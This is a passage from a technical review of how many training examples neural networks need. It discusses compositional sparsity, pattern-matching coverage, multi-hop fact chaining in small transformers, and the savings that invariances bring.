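The zigzag also has K = 2. Its steepness helps make it hard for a shallow network, but also makes each layer of the deep network double the errors it receives. Such examples show that depth can save an enormous number of units, but they are a poor guide to how easily training would find the deep solution.

### From parameters to examples

Mhaskar and colleagues use the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension to estimate the number of examples needed from the number of parameters. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that a class of yes-or-no functions can label in every possible way. If a class can label 1,000 inputs in every way, then seeing the labels of 500 rules out no labeling of the other 500. Blumer and colleagues showed that the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to this dimension.

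A network's VC dimension is at most proportional to the number of parameters times the number of arithmetic operations. In the worked case, the deep network has seven nodes of 100 units, with four parameters and up to eight operations per unit, so the product is 2,800 × 5,600, or about 16 million. The shallow network has 10^8 units with ten parameters and 18 operations each, so its product is about 1.8 × 10^18, roughly a hundred billion times as large. Both are loose upper limits, so the comparison shows that the deep network has a far better guarantee, but it does not prove that the shallow network would actually need that many examples.

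*Nonparametric Regression Using Deep Neural Networks with ReLU Activation Function* (Schmidt-Hieber, 2017) studies how accurately a learner can recover a function from P inputs with noisy outputs. Statisticians have long known that if the function is only assumed to have β degrees of smoothness in d variables, the best achievable squared error shrinks like P^(−2β/(2β+d)). Schmidt-Hieber proved that for a composition of functions that each depend on at most k variables, a suitable deep network achieves P^(−2β/(2β+k)), up to logarithmic factors, provided those functions have bounded slopes (β ≥ 1).

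If the function is only assumed to have bounded slopes (β = 1), the squared error falls as P^(−1/5) for eight inputs with no structure, and as P^(−1/2) for a tree of functions that each take two inputs. Ignoring constants, reaching a squared error of 0.01, a typical error of 0.1, takes about 10^10 examples without the structure and 10^4 with it. Each further halving of the squared error takes 32 times as many examples without the structure and four times as many with it.

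Roughness compounds across levels, much as steep slopes did before. If the functions on all three levels are only as smooth as a square root is near zero (β = 1/2), the effective smoothness at the bottom is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. The squared error then shrinks only as P^(−1/9), so reaching 0.01 takes about 10^18 examples even with the tree.

Schmidt-Hieber also proved that no method can beat the compositional rate by more than logarithmic factors across the whole class of such functions. Some standard methods do much worse, including wavelet estimators, which build a function from a fixed set of localised ripples. When the target is a function of the sum of eight inputs, again with β = 1, their error can fall no faster than P^(−1/5), while the network's falls as P^(−2/3). At these rates, a squared error of 0.01 takes 10^10 examples with wavelets and 1,000 with the network. The sum depends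 on all eight inputs, but it is so smooth that learning it adds almost nothing to the number of examples the network needs.

The learner does not need to know the wiring in advance. Schmidt-Hieber limits how many connections may be active but lets the fitting procedure choose which ones. Making this choice requires little extra information, as the running example shows. Suppose someone had shuffled the eight positions of every string in the same unknown way. There are 8! = 40,320 possible shuffles, so the learner would need at most 10.6 nats in addition to the original 339.8, which adds about five labels to the minimum count.

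The procedure must find a network whose training error is close to the lowest possible. Schmidt-Hieber includes the gap between the two as a separate term in the theorem, and shows that if it is large, the prediction error stays large however much data there is. The paper doesn't establish whether gradient descent makes this gap small.

These results also assume fewer active parameters than examples, which doesn't describe most large networks today. Huang, Rosasco and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks*, limit the size of the weights instead of their number. They take the square root of the sum of squared weights in each layer, with a small adjustment for constant terms, and cap the product over all layers. The network can then be as wide as one likes. For a binary tree whose nodes have β = 1, their bound on the squared error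 in excess of the best possible is

P^(−1/(6 log2 d + 2)).

The exponent now depends on the number of inputs, d, only through its logarithm. At d = 8, however, the rate is P^(−1/20), which is worse than the P^(−1/5) available without assuming any structure. The new bound becomes better only at 128 inputs, where it gives P^(−1/44) against P^(−1/65). At 1,024 inputs, it gives P^(−1/62) against P^(−1/513). Huang and colleagues say they do not know whether their bound is sharp, so it probably understates what such networks can do. The bound also applies to the best network under the cap, and again nothing guarantees that training finds that network.

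### Every function a computer can compute

According to Danhofer and colleagues and to Poggio, all real tasks that matter in practice are compositionally sparse. They prove that every efficiently computable function is compositionally sparse, where "efficiently" means in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the size of the input.

The proof uses a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes one cell of a long tape at a time. The tape's contents after each step form one row of a grid, with the machine's position and internal state recorded in the cell where it stands. Each entry then depends only on the entries for the same cell and its two neighbours in the row above. A machine that runs for T steps can touch at most about T cells, so the grid has about T × T entries, and a polynomial number of steps gives a polynomial number of nodes. Danhofer and colleagues use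 a smaller construction with about T log T logic gates, or some 20 million for a machine that takes a million steps. They then split any gate with many inputs into a tree of two-input gates, so that an AND of twelve inputs becomes eleven two-input ANDs.

Poggio (2026), in *A Perspective*, draws the widest conclusion, that every function an AI system computes must have a compositionally sparse form because every AI system runs on a digital computer.

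The theorem is correct, but the property it describes is too common to explain why some tasks are easy to learn. Sorting a list, multiplying two numbers and encrypting a message are all compositionally sparse in this sense, and so is labelling a photograph if any program can do it. The unrolled machine may also have as many levels as it takes steps, which can be far more than the three gentle levels of the tree. Poggio and colleagues had already warned in 2016 that "generic compositionality of this type does not guarantee good approximation properties" in deep networks.

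Sparsity still limits how many examples a learner needs to have enough information. Take functions of 100 bits that a circuit of 1,000 two-input gates can compute. Each gate is one of 16 possible types and takes its two inputs from at most 1,100 places, so there are at most (16 × 1,100²)^1,000 such circuits. The logarithm of that number is about 16,800 nats. By the theorem of Blumer and colleagues, 168,000 random examples are enough for 90% accuracy with 95% confidence, if the learner can find a circuit that fits them all. A flat learner would face 2^100 (about 10^30) different inputs.

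### Easy to compute and hard to learn

Cryptography shows how much depends on that "if". In 1986 Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali constructed functions that anyone with a secret key can compute quickly, but whose outputs look random to everyone else. They assumed only that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. Most cryptographers believe this, though nobody has proved it.

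Their construction is itself a composition of one small rule, applied d times, once for each bit of the input. The rule uses a generator, a small program that stretches a short random string into one twice as long, which no efficient test can distinguish from a truly random string. The generator first stretches a starting string, called the key, and the first input bit determines whether to keep the left or the right half. The generator then stretches that half, the second bit determines which half to keep, and so on. The string left after d bits is the output.

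If a learner could see many inputs with their outputs and then predict new outputs better than chance, it could be used to tell the function from coin flips, which the construction rules out for any efficient algorithm. Danhofer and colleagues point out that this holds whatever form the learner's hypotheses take. Training a network of practical size for a practical time is an efficient algorithm, so the theorem covers it.

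A 128-bit key gives 2^128 candidate functions, or 88.7 nats, so by the same theorem as before, about 920 examples would give the learner enough information. But trying the keys one by one at a billion billion a second would take about ten trillion years. Compositional sparsity can therefore keep the number of examples small without making learning feasible.

Danhofer and colleagues accept this but reply that it concerns the worst case. Functions found in nature aren't selected to be hard to learn, and many sparse functions are easy to learn. They give the example of polynomials with s terms over d binary variables, which a known method recovers from on the order of s²d examples. Learning also becomes feasible when the training data include intermediate labels for each sub-function. This is a fair reply, but if photographs and sentences are learnable and ciphers are not, some further property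 of photographs and sentences must explain the difference, since all three are compositionally sparse.

Poggio's 2026 essay makes a stronger claim about training than the 2025 position paper he wrote with Danhofer and colleagues. He argues in the essay that sparsity makes training tractable because the number of parameters is not exponential. This argument cannot be right as it stands, because a cipher with a 128-bit key has very few parameters and is still hard to learn. The position paper says that the understanding of how networks learn sparse compositional representations "remains comparatively underdeveloped" beside the theory of approximation. It lists as an open question whether gradient descent alone can discover a sparse structure or whether the designer has to add something that pushes the network towards one.

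*Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction* (Zhou, Dovrolis and Mussmann, October 2026) gives a partial answer for small networks. The researchers generated targets with eight inputs and smooth two-input nodes, including the same binary tree, and trained networks on 512 to 32,768 examples. Some networks were dense, with every unit connected to every unit in the next layer, while others had the same layers but only the connections in the target's diagram. Averaged over the range of training-set sizes, the pre-wired networks had roughly 40% less error on the tree. The hidden layers of the dense networks did contain intermediate values of the target, but the researchers could recover them less accurately than from the pre-wired networks. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because removing connections also changes a network's starting weights, but it suggests that ordinary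 training gets only part of the benefit the theory allows.

Zhou and colleagues also tried a network that learns its own wiring. Each unit has a position in a three-dimensional space, only units close to one another connect, and training moves the positions along with the weights. Without any information about the target's diagram, this network made up about half the difference on the tree. But its bias toward sparse wiring hurt when the target was a single function of all eight inputs with no smaller parts, and the ordinary dense network did better.

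## The view that networks match patterns and pay for every extra step

In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, ordinary training recovered only part of a target's structure. Some researchers think this is typical. They think a trained network handles a new input mainly based on its similarity to inputs it has already seen. On this view, an answer that takes more steps to work out needs more training data, because the network must be trained on enough similar examples of each combination of steps.

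Psychologists have long distinguished two ways of sorting things into categories. A rule learner uses the fewest features that separate the categories, while an exemplar learner compares a new thing with remembered examples on all their features. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2022; first released in 2021) turned this distinction into a test for neural networks. Suppose a learner sees green diamonds labelled "dax" and purple diamonds labelled "fep", and must then label a green circle. Both kinds of learner answer "dax", because only colour has varied. If the learner also sees purple circles labelled "fep", colour still explains every label, so a rule learner still answers "dax". An exemplar learner now has no reason to prefer either label, because the green circle shares its colour with the daxes and its shape with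 some of the feps. The more accuracy falls when the purple circles are added, the more the learner relies on exemplars.

The standard networks in the tests did get worse. One small network classified film reviews as positive or negative. When its training reviews did not contain the word "film", it classified reviews containing the word with 84% accuracy. When the word appeared in half of the training reviews with one label and in none with the other, accuracy on "film" reviews with the second label fell to 30.1%. Accuracy fell partly because a single word is easier to learn than the tone of a review. With photographs of faces, however, accuracy also fell for pairs of features that were equally easy to learn. In one case, leaving out the photographs of blond women raised a network's accuracy on blond men from 60% to 75%.

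Researchers disagree about whether larger language models also learn this way. *Humans and transformer LMs* (2026) compared how GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, learned the behaviour of verbs with a baseline that only counted the words around each verb. In the baseline, verbs of the same class first drifted apart and later converged, but GPT-2 did not show this pattern. *Exemplars in Disguise* (2026), however, argues that pure exemplar models can mimic learning that starts from abstractions. If so, learning curves alone will not show which way a model learns.

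### Fragments that behave alike

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, define pattern matching precisely enough to predict, before any training, which new inputs a network should get right. In their simplest task, each input is three tokens, which are symbols from a fixed list. One table maps the first two tokens to a hidden symbol, and a second table maps the hidden symbol and the third token to the answer. The learner sees only the tokens and the answer.

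In the running example, the pairs 3 5 and 1 6 both make the hidden symbol c, and 0 0 makes a. Suppose 4 4 also makes c, and the training data contain the following answers. A dash marks a string the learner has not seen.

| First two tokens | Third token 1 | Third token 2 | Third token 4 | Third token 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 5 | – | 6 | 1 | – |
| 1 6 | – | 6 | – | 0 |
| 4 4 | 5 | – | – | 0 |
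| 0 0 | 5 | 3 | – | – |

In the data, 3 5 and 1 6 both appear before a 2, and the answer is 6 each time. Chang and colleagues call two fragments functionally equivalent if they share at least w contexts in the data and give the same answer in every context they share. Each shared context is called a witness. If one witness is enough (w = 1), the learner can replace 3 5 with 1 6 and infer that 1 6 4 gives 1, because 3 5 4 does.

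Exchanges can also form chains. The learner has never seen 3 5 and 4 4 in the same context, but it can change 3 5 1 into 1 6 1 and then into 4 4 1, which gives 5. Chang and colleagues represent these chains with a substitution graph, which has a point for every possible string and a line between any two strings that differ only by an exchange of equivalent fragments. Coverage is the set of unseen strings connected to a seen string by a chain of lines. A learner that relies only on exchanges can predict the answers for these strings but has no basis for predicting others.

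A single witness can mislead. In the table, 4 4 and 0 0 both give 5 before a 1, but this is a coincidence, because they make different hidden symbols. A learner that accepts one witness would treat them as interchangeable and get both 6 (through 1 6) and 3 (through 0 0) as answers for 4 4 2. Requiring two witnesses removes this false link, but in a table this small it also removes both true links, and the learner needs more data to get them back.

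Chang and colleagues tested the definition on random tables over 50 tokens, which give 125,000 possible strings. They set aside 30% of the entries in each table and excluded every string that depended on them from training, which left about 61,000 strings. They then trained GPT-2 from scratch on training sets of various sizes drawn from these strings. Accuracy stayed at chance (one in 50), however long training lasted, on strings outside the coverage, meaning those that depended on an entry absent from the training set.

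Within the coverage, success depended on how many witnesses a string had. With 5,000 training strings, one witness was enough to connect every test string to the data, but the network still failed to generalise. With 10,000, it learned strings with many witnesses quickly and those with few witnesses late, even over 50,000 passes through the data. The network therefore behaved as if it needed more than one witness.

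The researchers also found that the network's internal states for pairs with the same hidden symbol formed clusters, which were tighter where there were more witnesses. When they transplanted such a state from one input into the processing of another, the answer changed to match the transplanted state. So the network had formed an abstraction, something like "c", although it was never shown one. Pattern matching in this sense can produce hidden features, and the theory is about how much evidence a network needs to form them.

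### What a second and a third step cost

Let n be the number of possible tokens, which corresponds to v in the running example. Chang and colleagues prove that about

n^(2.5 − 0.5/w)

random training strings, ignoring logarithmic factors, are enough to cover every string built from table entries that occur in the data. For two or more witnesses they also prove that, on some tasks, a learner with substantially fewer strings will probably fail.

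A rough calculation gives the same exponent. If the training set contains P of the n³ possible strings, any given string is in it with probability q = P/n³. There are n² pairs and n hidden symbols, so each pair has about n synonyms. Two synonyms share a context whenever the data contain both of them followed by the same third token, which happens for about n × q² third tokens. When this number is small, the chance that two synonyms share at least w contexts is roughly (n × q²)^w. Each pair needs a link to at least one of its n synonyms, so n × (n × q²)^w must be around 1. Solving for q gives q = n^(−0.5 − 0.5/w), and multiplying by n³ gives the formula for P.

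The formula gives n² for one witness and n^2.25 for two, and it approaches n^2.5 for very many. With 50 tokens, that is 2,500, about 6,600 and about 17,700 examples, leaving out constant factors. A flat learner would need to see most of the 125,000 strings. Even an ideal learner would need close to 5,000 strings to determine both tables completely, because the tables have 5,000 entries in total and each answer supplies at most as much information as one entry. For a two-step task, then, a pattern matcher needs noticeably more examples than an ideal learner, but not prohibitively many.

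Chang and colleagues varied n from 50 to 200 and looked for the smallest training set with which GPT-2 reached 99% accuracy on unseen strings. They allowed it 100 more passes through the data after it had fitted the training set. The required training set size grew as n^2.26, within the predicted range and very close to the formula's value for two witnesses. With 50 tokens, accuracy jumped from failure to complete success near 20,000 strings, about a third of the 61,000 available. At that size, two synonyms share nearly four contexts on average, compared with about one at 10,000.

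Two harder tasks had inputs of four tokens. In the first, each half of the string determines a hidden symbol and a third table combines the two symbols, as in the two-level version of the running example. The measured exponent was 2.43. The second was a chain of three steps, where each step after the first combines the previous result with one new token. Its exponent was 2.58. Going from two steps in a chain to three multiplies the number of possible strings by n. If the constant factors are similar, it multiplies the data required by about n^0.32, or 3.5 for a vocabulary of 50 tokens. An ideal learner would need only about 1.5 times as much data, because it has three tables to fill instead of two.

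Making the network bigger did not reduce how quickly the number of examples needed grew with n. For networks of 68 million, 96 million and 1.5 billion parameters, the exponent stayed between 2.13 and 2.28 for two steps and between 2.50 and 2.61 for three. Mamba, a network with a different architecture, also fell within the predicted range on the two-step task. The task with two halves had less regular exponents, from 2.17 to 2.47, and at the largest size its exponent was lower than that of the two-step chain. Each threshold is known only to within about 25%, and over a fourfold range of n such errors could move an exponent by around 0.2. The gap between two steps and three appeared at every size, so it is much better supported than the difference between 2.26 and 2.43.

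The limit of 100 extra passes also affects the thresholds. Chang and colleagues accept that a network might eventually generalise from less data if training continued indefinitely, so the exponents describe how much data a network needs under this limit.

### When one variable acts along two paths

In these tasks, each token affects the answer along a single path. Danhofer and colleagues' definition of compositional sparsity also allows one value to feed several later steps. Chang and colleagues built such a task, in which the second token helps determine the hidden symbol and is also a direct input to the second step.

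This means 3 5 can no longer be exchanged for 1 6. Both pairs still make c, but the second step now also depends on the 5 or the 6, so it may give different answers. Only pairs with the same second token remain interchangeable. With 50 tokens, about 50 pairs make each hidden symbol, but on average only one of them has any particular second token, so a pair has hardly any others it can be exchanged with. Chang and colleagues call this problem path ambiguity.

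GPT-2 failed to generalise fully on this task within the usual training time, even with 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 available strings. The version with 1.5 billion parameters did no better, and Mamba showed the same trend. GPT-2 reached 96% after 36,000 passes through the data, but its internal states grouped the pairs by the combination of hidden symbol and second token. It had learned many separate versions of "c" instead of the single abstraction that would have made the task easier.

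This result fits poorly with the theory of depth, because a network of modest size can represent both tasks. Chang and colleagues suggest that path ambiguity may partly explain why language models struggle with planning, which requires tracking intermediate states that affect the outcome in several ways. They did not test planning, so this remains a conjecture.

They also trained networks to write out the hidden symbols before the answer, a practice known as chain of thought. The exponent for three steps fell from 2.58 to 1.76, and tasks of two, three and five steps had nearly identical exponents. Writing out the steps turns a long chain into a series of single lookups, each of which the network can learn separately. An exponent below 2 could not last if the test included every table entry, because a random table has n² entries and a learner cannot guess one it has never seen. The important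 finding is that extra steps stopped raising the exponent. (Theories of learning from intermediate labels explain why, and come later.)

Written steps improved accuracy on the task with two paths, but the network still made errors under conditions in which it mastered the plain two-step task. Chang and colleagues think the examples still gave it too little evidence that different pairs making the same hidden symbol should lead to the same second step.

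### Chains of facts

The learner can't see the tables in these experiments. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) studied a task in which the learner sees every table entry from the start. The task has 500 invented people in five layers of 100. Twenty relations, such as "instructor" and "teacher", link each person to people in the next layer. The training text states every link as a fact, such as that Jennifer's instructor is Robert.

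It also contains questions that need several facts, such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" Each fact the answer depends on counts as one hop. The network, again a GPT-2 trained from scratch, must give the name without first writing down the people in between. The researchers then tested it on questions missing from its training set.

With 20,000 two-hop questions, accuracy was 99.9%. With 20,000 three-hop questions, it was 2.5%, little better than the 1% expected from guessing among the people in the right layer. Three-hop accuracy reached 94.6% with ten times as many questions. Four-hop accuracy was only 6.3% with 50 times as many, and reached 100% with 100 times as many. Each question starts from one of the 100 people in the bottom layer, and each hop can use any of the 20 relations, so the number of possible questions is easy to count.

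| Hops | Possible questions | Largest training set that failed | Smallest that succeeded | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | none tried | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

The data required grew exponentially with the number of hops, by a factor of ten per hop. The number of possible questions grew twentyfold, so the share needed for training halved with each hop. A flat learner trained on half of the questions would learn nothing about the rest, so the network was certainly generalising. As on the Random Hierarchy Model, the data required grew far more slowly than the number of possible inputs.

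A smaller version of the task, with 250 people and 10 relations, gave shares of 80%, 40% and 16%. The number of examples needed again grew more slowly than the number of questions.

These figures are rough because Yao and colleagues tried only a few training-set sizes. Their smallest training set for two hops had 20,000 questions, and the true requirement could be much lower. Three hops required between 100,000 and 200,000 questions, and four required between one and two million, so the fourth hop multiplied the requirement by five to 20. At 20 times, the requirement would have grown as fast as the space of questions. The results fit exponential growth, but three hop counts are too few to establish the rate or to show that it continues.

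The contrast between the network and an ideal learner is sharper here than in the tasks of Chang and colleagues. The training text states all 10,000 facts. Someone who read it would need only a few example questions to see how the facts chain together, but the network needed two million four-hop questions.

### Combinations, not just length

A four-hop question takes more lookups than a two-hop one, and there are far more ways to combine its relations. Yao and colleagues tried to separate these two effects by restricting the relations allowed in the first two hops of four-hop questions. With only one relation allowed in each, the network learned the task from the basic 20,000 questions. As they raised the number of allowed relations from one to 20, the number of training questions it needed rose steeply. They conclude that four-hop questions take more examples to learn mainly because there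 are more relation combinations.

Their conclusion is probably right about the main cause, but the test doesn't fully isolate the effect of an extra lookup. If the first two relations never change, each starting person always leads to the same person two layers up. The network can then learn those two lookups as one, and there are only 40,000 possible questions, as in the two-hop task. The experiment therefore shows that the network needs more examples when the combinations multiply, but not how many more it would need for an extra lookup that it actually had to perform.

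The network did look up the facts one by one when it had enough data, with different layers handling different hops. Yao and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read its internal states, and these could identify everyone along the chain from the states at the last position before the answer. The researchers then replaced the internal state in one layer at a time with the state from a question that differed in just one of these people. Changing the first person had the greatest effect in the first layer, changing the second mattered mainly in the second and third, and changing people further along the chain mattered in deeper layers.

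Longer chains need more layers as well as more data. On the smaller version of the task, a three-layer network reached 96% on two hops, 55% on three and 38% on four, while a five-layer network reached at least 95% on all of them. Yao and colleagues also proved that, for some sets of relations, the number of layers must grow in proportion to the number of hops if the width and numerical precision are fixed. The proof assumes that the network's attention pattern (which positions it draws information from) does not depend on the starting person.

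A curriculum, which presents easier tasks before harder ones, greatly reduced the number of examples needed. When the researchers trained a network on two-hop questions, then added three-hop questions and finally four-hop ones, it learned the four-hop task from 100,000 four-hop questions instead of two million. Including the 32,000 two-hop and 100,000 three-hop questions, the total was 232,000, about a ninth of the original number. For three hops, the total fell from 200,000 to 72,000. Mixing the same questions together from the start gave only modest gains, and the four-hop task still required the full two million. The order mattered because the network learned the early lookups first and built the later ones on them.

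The curriculum helped only partly, since the number of new questions required still rose from 40,000 for three hops to 100,000 for four. Starting from a pretrained GPT-2 did not help, because it still needed 10 and 100 times the basic number of questions. On the smaller task, networks of up to 770 million parameters needed as many questions as the small one.

### What random tables leave out

The strongest objection to extending these results to ordinary tasks is that the researchers removed most of the regularity that such tasks have. In a random table, knowing the answer for one pair doesn't help predict the answer for another. But order doesn't matter in addition (3 + 5 equals 5 + 3), so a learner that discovers this can fill in almost half of an addition table without seeing it. Chang and colleagues acknowledge the objection and name two ways a network might generalise beyond its coverage.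 It could use algebraic properties that hold for all inputs, such as the one above, or it could reuse one operation at several steps and apply what it learns at one step to the others. Their two-step task used a different table for each step, which ruled out the second way.

Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, show that algebraic regularities can help networks mostly by giving them more training examples that match the test cases. They trained transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, on sequences of operations and tested them on new sequences. When the operations were random one-to-one tables, networks that saw only final answers scored exactly 0%. When they were operations on text, such as sorting letters or picking the most common one, the same kind of network often did well. Different sequences of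 text operations often amount to the same function. For example, sorting the letters and then picking the most common one gives the same result as picking it first and then sorting. Accuracy was about 4% when no test sequence had an equivalent in the training data, and about 70% when all of them did.

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) give better evidence for reuse in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*. In an ordinary transformer, each layer has its own parameters, so a fact stored in an early layer may be unavailable when a later layer needs it for the second hop. They instead trained networks that pass the input through the same few layers repeatedly, which makes every stored fact available at every step. They built 40,000 facts and left 5% of them out of all the two-hop training questions, so these facts appeared only singly in training. They then asked two-hop questions that combined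 the withheld facts. A network could not answer these questions by exchanging fragments, because no training question had placed these facts in a shared context.

Ordinary networks failed completely, including one with eight layers that used as much computation as the looped network. The looped network memorised its training data after around 100 passes but learned to answer the questions only after around 10,000. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that a looped network fell short of perfect accuracy on questions of this kind, whereas earlier work had reached nearly 100% by training on written steps. Reusing layers therefore lets a network get past the coverage boundary, but it still takes a great deal of training.

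In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026), the task is to predict the next values of a row of cells, each 0 or 1. A cell's next value is the parity of that cell and its two neighbours. Gray hid the outcome of one of the eight possible three-cell patterns throughout training. A vote among the patterns most similar to the hidden one gives the wrong answer, as in the parity task of Bengio and colleagues.

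A two-layer transformer could still recover the missing entry because Gray trained it to predict four steps in a row, so a wrong guess for the hidden pattern caused errors a step later in cells that the training data did reveal. Recovery succeeded in only 8 of 80 short runs, but longer training on patterns that the network had at first failed to recover succeeded in 47 of 60 runs. On a related rule, networks that predicted only one step at a time never succeeded. The result refutes the claim that transformers can only interpolate between examples. However, it depended on a single rule that applied to every cell at every step, which gave the network many indirect clues to the missing entry, unlike a random table used once in a chain.

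Experiments with language models and invented facts mostly agree with the pattern-matching view. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained a model on facts about invented people until it answered 97% of single-fact questions correctly, and found that it still failed to combine the facts. They then tried nine ways of adding combined facts to the training text. The model learned to answer new combined questions about people who had appeared in such text, but never about people who had not. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that larger models, including GPT-4o, also failed to combine two invented facts learned by fine-tuning, though they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a natural one, which would have appeared in many contexts during their original training.

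Some recent models can chain familiar facts without writing out the intermediate steps. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tested this with questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, since superseded, answered 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop ones. Anthropic's older Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%. Accuracy fell sharply with the extra hop in both models, even though they could recall the individual facts. Nobody knows how many related combinations were in the training data, so the scores don't show how many examples each extra hop requires.

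## How much invariance saves

The networks of Chang and colleagues learned to treat different pairs as the same hidden symbol, but only after they saw several witnesses for each pair. A designer who knew in advance which inputs were equivalent could spare a network from learning these equivalences. An invariance is this kind of equivalence, in which a change to the input, such as a shift or a swap of synonyms, leaves the label or an internal representation unchanged. The three views differ on how many examples an invariance saves and whether a designer has to supply it.

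### One example for a whole orbit

Mathematicians describe a known symmetry with a group, a set of transformations that can be undone and chained together without leaving the set. The turns of a picture by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group with four members. The orbit of a picture is the set of all pictures the group can transform it into. If no member of the group changes the label, one labelled example gives the label of every picture in its orbit, so the saving is at most a factor of the group's size. It can be smaller, since a plain disc looks the same after every turn and is the only picture in its orbit.

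Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, calculated the saving for a method much like the Gaussian learners of Bengio and colleagues. A symmetry group of size |G| improves the best achievable squared error from the familiar P^(−2β/(2β+d)), where β is the smoothness, to

(|G| × P)^(−2β/(2β+d)),

leaving out constants. Each example does the work of |G| examples. Tahmasebi and Jegelka also prove that no other method beats this rate across the whole class of symmetric functions by more than a constant factor.

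A circle shows where the factor comes from. Any smooth function on a circle is a sum of waves, with one sine and one cosine for each whole-number frequency. Suppose the function's left half is the mirror image of its right half. At even frequencies only the cosine has this symmetry, and at odd frequencies only the sine does. Only half of the waves remain, so the learner has half as many coefficients to estimate from the same data. For a general group G, the share of waves that remain approaches 1/|G| as the frequency rises.

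For a 32 by 32 image, the group of shifts has 32 × 32 = 1,024 members. At best, building shift invariance into a model would make the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10 as useful as about 51 million. This is an upper limit because the calculation assumes that pixels pushed off one edge reappear at the opposite edge, which doesn't happen in photographs, and because a large shift can push the subject out of the frame.

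Even if shift invariance saved the full factor of 1,024, or about e^7, a generic task with ImageNet's effective dimension would still need about e^43 examples, or 5 × 10^18, instead of e^50. The gain in accuracy is also small. With β = 1 and d = 50, multiplying the data by 1,024 lowers the squared error by only about 23%.

When the group is infinite, as with rotations through any angle, the symmetry instead removes variables from the problem, at most as many as it takes to specify one transformation. Tahmasebi and Jegelka give the example of an object described by a set of points in space. Ten points have 30 coordinates, but the label doesn't change when the object moves (three numbers) or turns (three more), which leaves 24. On Petrini's grid, with ten steps per axis, removing six dimensions reduces the number of cells by a factor of a million. The order in which the points are listed doesn't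 matter either, which saves another factor of 10!, or 3.6 million.

Invariance can reduce the number of examples a learner needs by a factor as large as 10!. *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (Bietti, Venturi and Bruna, 2021) shows that a learner approaches the full saving only when it has many examples. A linear function of eight numbers has eight coefficients. If the order of the numbers doesn't matter, all the coefficients must be equal, so only one is left to estimate. That is an eightfold saving, although there are 40,320 ways to order the numbers. The rest of the saving applies to fine detail, which a learner with little data isn't yet estimating.

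The make-up of the group matters as well as its size. In one experiment, Bietti and colleagues trained on functions of 12 numbers. Allowing shifts within each of six blocks of two gave a group with 64 members, while two blocks of six gave 36. The benefit appeared later for the blocks of two, even though their group was larger. Many of its members move only a few numbers (swapping one pair leaves ten of the 12 in place), so knowing about them makes a difference only when the function is finely detailed.

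Bietti and colleagues also consider small deformations, modeled as reorderings that roughly preserve the distances between pixels. There are at least 1.7^d of these, so the saving can grow exponentially with d, but so does the number of examples needed. If a learner needs 10^d examples, dividing by 1.7^d still leaves nearly 6^d. Bietti and colleagues therefore describe the rates as "generically cursed by dimension" and suggest that the remaining savings must come from locality and hierarchy. *Learning Multi-Index Models with Hyper-Kernel Ridge Regression* (Huang, Labarrière and colleagues, 2025) likewise turns to compositional structure because invariance alone seems insufficient to explain how well deep networks perform.

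### The argument for capsules

Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, argued that the way convolutional networks handle shifts becomes impractical for other changes of viewpoint. The network needs either copies of each detector at a grid of angles, sizes and so on, or labelled examples at all of them. The number of copies or examples grows exponentially with the number of dimensions of the transformation.

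An affine transformation of a flat picture (any combination of shifting, turning, stretching and slanting) takes six numbers to specify, two of them for the shift. With ten settings for each of the other four, a network would need 10,000 copies of each detector, or 10,000 times as many examples. This agrees with the theory for infinite groups, in which removing four dimensions saves a factor of 10,000 on the same grid.

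The claim is argued for but not proved. Its exponent is the number of dimensions of the transformation, which stays at four however many pixels the picture has. The exponent becomes a serious obstacle when a scene contains several objects that turn independently. Five objects have 20 such dimensions, or 10^20 combinations of poses. As with Yuille and Liu's scenes, only a learner that separated the objects would avoid having to deal with them all.

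Sabour and colleagues proposed capsules as a way to avoid the grid. A capsule is a small group of units that outputs a list of numbers describing a part's pose, meaning its position, size, angle and other properties. Separate learned matrices turn the poses of the eye, nose and mouth into predictions of the face's pose, and if the predictions agree, the face capsule becomes active. When a face tilts, its parts tilt together, so the predictions change together and still agree. The matrices describe how the parts fit the whole, which doesn't depend on the viewpoint, so in principle the network needs no new examples for tilted faces.

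Sabour and colleagues trained a capsule network and a convolutional network on handwritten digits that varied in position. Both scored 99.2% on similar digits. On digits with small random affine transformations, the capsule network scored 79% and the convolutional one 66%. The capsules helped, but a network that had fully captured the symmetry would not have lost 20 points. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of seven capsule networks had a 10.6% error rate, about the same as the first convolutional networks tried on it. According to *Fast Dynamic Routing Based on Weighted Kernel Density Estimation* (2018), capsules required too much computation to use on large datasets such as ImageNet, so the design was never tested at the scale needed to evaluate the argument for it.

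### Synonyms as an unknown symmetry

The invariance that matters in the running example is the exchange of synonyms. Knowing about shifts would not help, because shifting a string by one place changes every pair in it. Replacing each pair of digits with its letter reduces the 8^8 strings to 8^4 = 4,096 strings of four letters. Replacing each pair of letters with its capital leaves 8^2 = 64 pairs of capitals, which the top table reduces to eight classes.

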